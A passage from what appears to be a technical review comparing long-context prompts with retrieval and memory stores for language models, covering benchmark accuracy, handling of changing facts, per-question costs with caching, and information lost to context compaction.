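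These models are now several generations old. In March 2026, *Facts as First Class Objects* reported no such effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompts contained up to 7,000 invented pharmacology facts, such as how strongly a numbered compound binds to a numbered target, and the longest filled 97.5% of a 200,000-token window. Claude returned the exact value in 99% to 100% of cases at every prompt size. It also made no errors on 1,000 facts chosen to be easy to confuse. GPT-4o, an older model, gave no correct answers with 3,000 facts, so a long window doesn't guarantee this ability.

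The two tasks differ too much for the newer result to overturn the older one. Liu and colleagues' main task required a model to judge which of several related passages answered a question. The pharmacology questions name a compound, a target and a type of measurement, and only one fact matches all three. Answering them is closer to the test with random identifiers, which Claude-1.3 could already do in 2023.

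A separate search also handles exact facts well. An ordinary search by sentence vectors gave Claude five facts per question and scored 100% with up to 10,000 facts, more than the context window could hold. But when documents were almost identical except for a value, it ranked the right one first only 20% of the time, no better than guessing.

### From needle tests to harder tasks

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 models on seven kinds of task with up to 128,000 tokens. Scores on the usual needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must find one fact in a long context, only weakly predicted a model's rank on realistic tasks. The table shows scores out of 100 for two of the models at the shortest and longest lengths.

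| Task | GPT-4o, 8,000 tokens | GPT-4o, 128,000 | Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 | Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling planted items | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| Answering from retrieved passages | 73.9 | 70.2 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Answering with citations | 45.4 | 44.3 | 36.3 | 2.9 |
| Ranking passages by relevance | 86.9 | 50.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |
| Summarising | 28.3 | 43.2 | 21.3 | 27.0 |

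GPT-4o's performance drops most on ranking, probably because the model has to compare many relevant passages instead of finding one. The scores are out of date, but the difficulty remains. Gemini 3 Flash also did badly in the million-token search described earlier, where many documents were similar.

### Facts spread over many places

Questions that need several facts are hard for a retriever, because it has to find all of them. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) measured this with questions that required two to four facts from different news articles. The retriever's ten top-ranked chunks included at least one necessary fact for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. With those chunks, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered 60%, 48% and 44% correctly. With a long prompt, the models reached 86%, 82% and 78%.

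This comparison favours the long prompt, which contained every necessary article and only 20 others, while the search covered all 609. It also used just 50 questions. A second test was fairer because both methods had the same 11 research papers. The long prompt did better with all five models, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gaps were for Claude Opus 4.6 (0.697 against 0.566) and GPT-5.5 (0.671 against 0.539). But there were only 38 answerable questions, so the lead amounts to just two to five questions.

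Part of the problem was that a chunk from the middle of a paper doesn't mention the authors or title that the questions used to identify the paper. Adding the title and abstract to the retrieved text helped four of the five models. Banerjee and colleagues did not test rewritten queries or a combination of word and vector search, which might have narrowed the gap further. Repeated searching doesn't necessarily close the gap. *LongR* (2026) trained a model to reason over long prompts, and it beat both a single search and an agent that could search repeatedly on LongBench v2, a set of difficult questions about long texts. Its training may explain some of that lead.

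A small test in *Facts as First Class Objects* had the opposite result. Each of its 19 questions required two of 500 pharmacology facts, for example to identify a drug by its targets and then give its potency. Claude answered 6 correctly with all the facts in its prompt, and 15 when a store looked up the relevant facts for each step. The prompt was only about 14,000 tokens long, so its length can't be the main reason for the lower score.

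The pharmacology test was probably hard because the facts all resembled each other, so attention had to separate the right ones from many close matches. When Banerjee and colleagues hid two related facts among unrelated sentences instead, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash combined them correctly at least 98% of the time in texts of up to a million characters.

### A summary of the whole

If a question concerns a whole document, there is no particular passage for a retriever to find. In the summarising test from Yen and colleagues' HELMET benchmark, GPT-4o's score for summaries of novels rose from 13.6 to 32.9 as its input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, because it could read more of the book. The gain depends on the model, since Llama 3.1 70B did slightly worse with 128,000 tokens than with 64,000. Yen and colleagues did not compare these summaries with any made from retrieved passages.

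Terranova, Ross and Birch (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering*, made a related comparison in which models summarized particular topics from meeting transcripts of about 13,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini had an F1 score of 27.7 with the whole transcript and 20.0 with 20 retrieved remarks. Qwen2.5 7B had a smaller gap, scoring 22.0 and 20.9. The models were small and the meetings short, so this is limited evidence about current models and whole books.

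### Long conversations

Terranova and colleagues' main test was LoCoMo, a set of ten artificial conversations that each span many sessions. They compared giving the model the whole conversation with giving it ten retrieved remarks, either alone or with worked examples. These are the F1 scores for GPT-4o mini, with the average number of tokens per question in the last row.

| Type of question | Whole conversation | Retrieved remarks | Retrieved remarks and examples |
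|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 31.8 | 30.0 | 32.2 |
| Several facts | 19.9 | 31.8 | 40.7 |
| Dates and times | 12.2 | 11.6 | 12.2 |
| General knowledge needed | 55.9 | 49.4 | 51.9 |
| No answer in the conversation | 52.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |
| Tokens per question | 23,132 | 649 | 969 |

The examples were questions from another conversation, with their correct answers and the model's comments on its mistakes. They taught the model how to answer but added no information about the conversation being tested. Results also varied by model. Llama 3.2 3B scored 32.5 on one-fact questions when given the whole conversation but only 6.5 when given retrieved remarks.

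Retrieval did best when the right response was to say that the conversation contained no answer. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) describes a similar pattern in LaRA, a 2025 benchmark with 11 models. Long prompts were better for reasoning and comparison, and retrieval was better for refusing unanswerable questions. But a system that refuses too often also does well on unanswerable questions. In Banerjee and colleagues' test with research papers, models given retrieved text refused 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% for models given the long prompt.

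The most direct evidence comes from LongMemEval, which has 500 questions about conversation histories of roughly 100,000 tokens. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini with the whole history and with Mem0, a system that extracts short facts and retrieves 20 of them for each question. With the whole history, GPT-5-mini scored 33 points higher on LongMemEval and 35 points higher on LoCoMo, but only seven points higher on PersonaMem v2, which is about users' lasting habits and preferences. The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 48.2% on LongMemEval with the whole history, slightly less than GPT-5-mini with Mem0, so the usefulness of a long prompt depends on how well the model can read it.

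Other groups used the same benchmark with different memory stores. *ZenBrain* (2026) retrieves five turns of the conversation. StateMem, from *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), was the best of several memory systems tested with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (Wang, 2026) combines extracted facts with session summaries and pieces of the original conversation.

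| Source | Store | Accuracy with whole history | Accuracy with store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit | Mem0 | 82.4% | 49.0% |
| *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* | Mem0 | 66.6% | 59.4% |
| *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* | StateMem | 66.6% | 65.6% |
| *ZenBrain* | ZenBrain | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Wang | facts, summaries and original text | 73.2% | 83.6% |

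Only the two figures within a row are comparable, because the groups used different models and grading. Even so, Mem0 scored 33 points below the whole history in one test and seven below it in another, which shows how much the result depends on the set-up. Wang's store is the only one in the table that beat the whole history, and it used about an eighth of the tokens. But this was a single run of Wang's own system with one model, using search settings tuned with the same evaluation software.

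Wang attributes the gain to removing distracting text. *Memory Tax* (2026) provides independent evidence that such text can do harm. In six comparisons, scores were 9 to 29 points higher with only the evidence needed for each question than with the full context. A perfect retriever could gain this much, but a real one would gain less because it would miss some of the evidence.

However, Wang also reports that a version with the extracted facts in front of the whole history scored 83.4%, almost the same as the version without the history. If distraction had caused the original deficit, adding the history should have lowered the score. The extracted facts therefore seem to have made the difference, and a model can be given those facts along with a long context.

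### Information that changes

A transcript keeps old and new statements in order, but the model has to notice which is current. A separate memory can decide this in advance, but any mistake it makes affects every later answer that relies on it. In one of Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's examples, a user says they go to yoga twice a week and later says three times. Mem0 returned the old figure, while GPT-5-mini gave the new one after reading the whole history.

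When a fact changes, Wang's system marks the old version as no longer valid, records when it changed and keeps it for questions about the past. The system correctly answered 87.5% of LongMemEval's questions about updated information. Wang doesn't separately report how a model given the whole history did on these questions, so the result doesn't show that the store handled updates better.

In both tests, the model received the entire history before any questions, whereas an agent's information changes while it works. Du cites MemoryArena, a 2026 benchmark of tasks in which later sessions depend on earlier ones. Agents with an active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, compared with roughly 45% for agents that relied on a long context alone. Tests limited to questions about old conversations may therefore underestimate how much a separate memory can help an agent.

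### When a store repays its cost

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit also measured what each method costs. For a history of about 101,600 tokens, Mem0 costs 4.37 cents to build and then 0.13 cents per question. Sending the whole history to GPT-5-mini costs 2.65 cents for the first question. Later questions cost about 0.36 cents each because of prompt caching, in which the provider reuses the saved keys and values and charges 90% less for the repeated tokens. For N questions, the totals in cents are

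store: 4.37 + 0.13N

whole history: 2.65 + 0.36(N − 1)

The store is cheaper when N is greater than about 9, or from roughly the tenth question. Without caching, each question about the whole history would cost 2.65 cents, and the store would be cheaper from the second question.

| Questions | Store | Whole history, cached | Whole history, not cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5¢ | 2.7¢ | 2.7¢ |
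| 2 | 4.6¢ | 3.0¢ | 5.3¢ |
| 5 | 5.0¢ | 4.1¢ | 13.3¢ |
| 10 | 5.7¢ | 5.9¢ | 26.5¢ |
| 20 | 7.0¢ | 9.5¢ | 53.0¢ |

With caching, the break-even point falls only from 13 questions to nine as the history grows from 30,000 tokens to 500,000, because a longer history raises both the cost of each question and the cost of building the store.

The timing of the questions matters more, because caches expire. Suppose a user asks ten questions over five visits, two per visit, and the cache expires between visits. Using the whole history then costs 5 × (2.65 + 0.36), or about 15 cents, more than two and a half times as much as using the store. For someone who returns every few days, the break-even point is closer to what it would be without caching.

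These totals don't account for accuracy. If the LongMemEval scores of 82.4% and 49.0% held for every question, the store would cost less per *correct* answer only after about 37 questions, even with the cache intact throughout. This calculation still leaves out the consequences of wrong answers. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) similarly criticises memory tests for reporting accuracy and token counts but not the extra success gained per dollar.

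*Facts as First Class Objects* reports a much larger saving, from $0.57 per question with 7,000 facts in the prompt to $0.002 with its store. The $0.57 figure appears to leave out caching. A 90% caching discount would reduce it to about $0.06, still nearly 30 times the price with the store. Extracting the facts costs $0.36 per thousand, or about $2.50 for all 7,000, so the store would recover that cost after five questions without caching and almost 40 with it.

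### When the history no longer fits

A long-running agent eventually fills any context window. Many systems then replace older text with a summary, a step called compaction. This removes the main advantage of a long context, which is that it keeps every detail.

In *Facts as First Class Objects*, Claude summarised 2,000 facts in about a thirty-seventh of their original length. It then answered 40% of 20 questions correctly and said it no longer had the information for the rest. In another test, a conversation contained 20 decisions about a software project, such as a ban on a particular database. Claude could state 91% of them after one round of compaction, 62% after two and 46% after three. It kept working without signalling that anything was missing.

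The size of the loss is uncertain. In a separate test of four models, after only fivefold compression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered nothing correctly while Claude Opus kept 45%, so the outcome must depend heavily on how the model writes the summary. The store of separate facts, which doesn't summarise anything, still gave the right answer every time.
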